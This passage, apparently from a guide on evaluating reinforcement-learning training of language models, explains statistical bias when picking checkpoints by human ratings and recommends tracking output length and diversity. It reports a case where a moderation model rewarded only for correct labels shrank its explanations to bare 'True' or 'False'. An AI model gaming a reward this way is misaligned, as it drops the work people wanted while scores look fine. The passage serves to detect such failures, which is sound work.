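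Early stopping gives up any later improvement, and it requires a second measure that the training reward doesn't influence. For open-ended text, that measure is usually human ratings, which are noisy. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each gets its own 200 judgements, the top scorer's measured win rate will be about 5 points above the average by luck alone. Researchers therefore need to collect new ratings for the chosen model before reporting its quality.

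Recording output length takes almost no effort and can reveal a failure that the score does not show. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) rewarded a model only for the correct label on each post. Its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, until some were little more than "True" or "False". The reward depended only on the label, so it could not reflect the loss of explanation.

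Measuring how often a model produces its most common output can reveal a collapse like the hotel review. Evaluators can also draw several samples per input and measure their variety, which reveals repetition that a single output can't show. They need to compare both figures with those from the model just before reinforcement learning, at similar output lengths.
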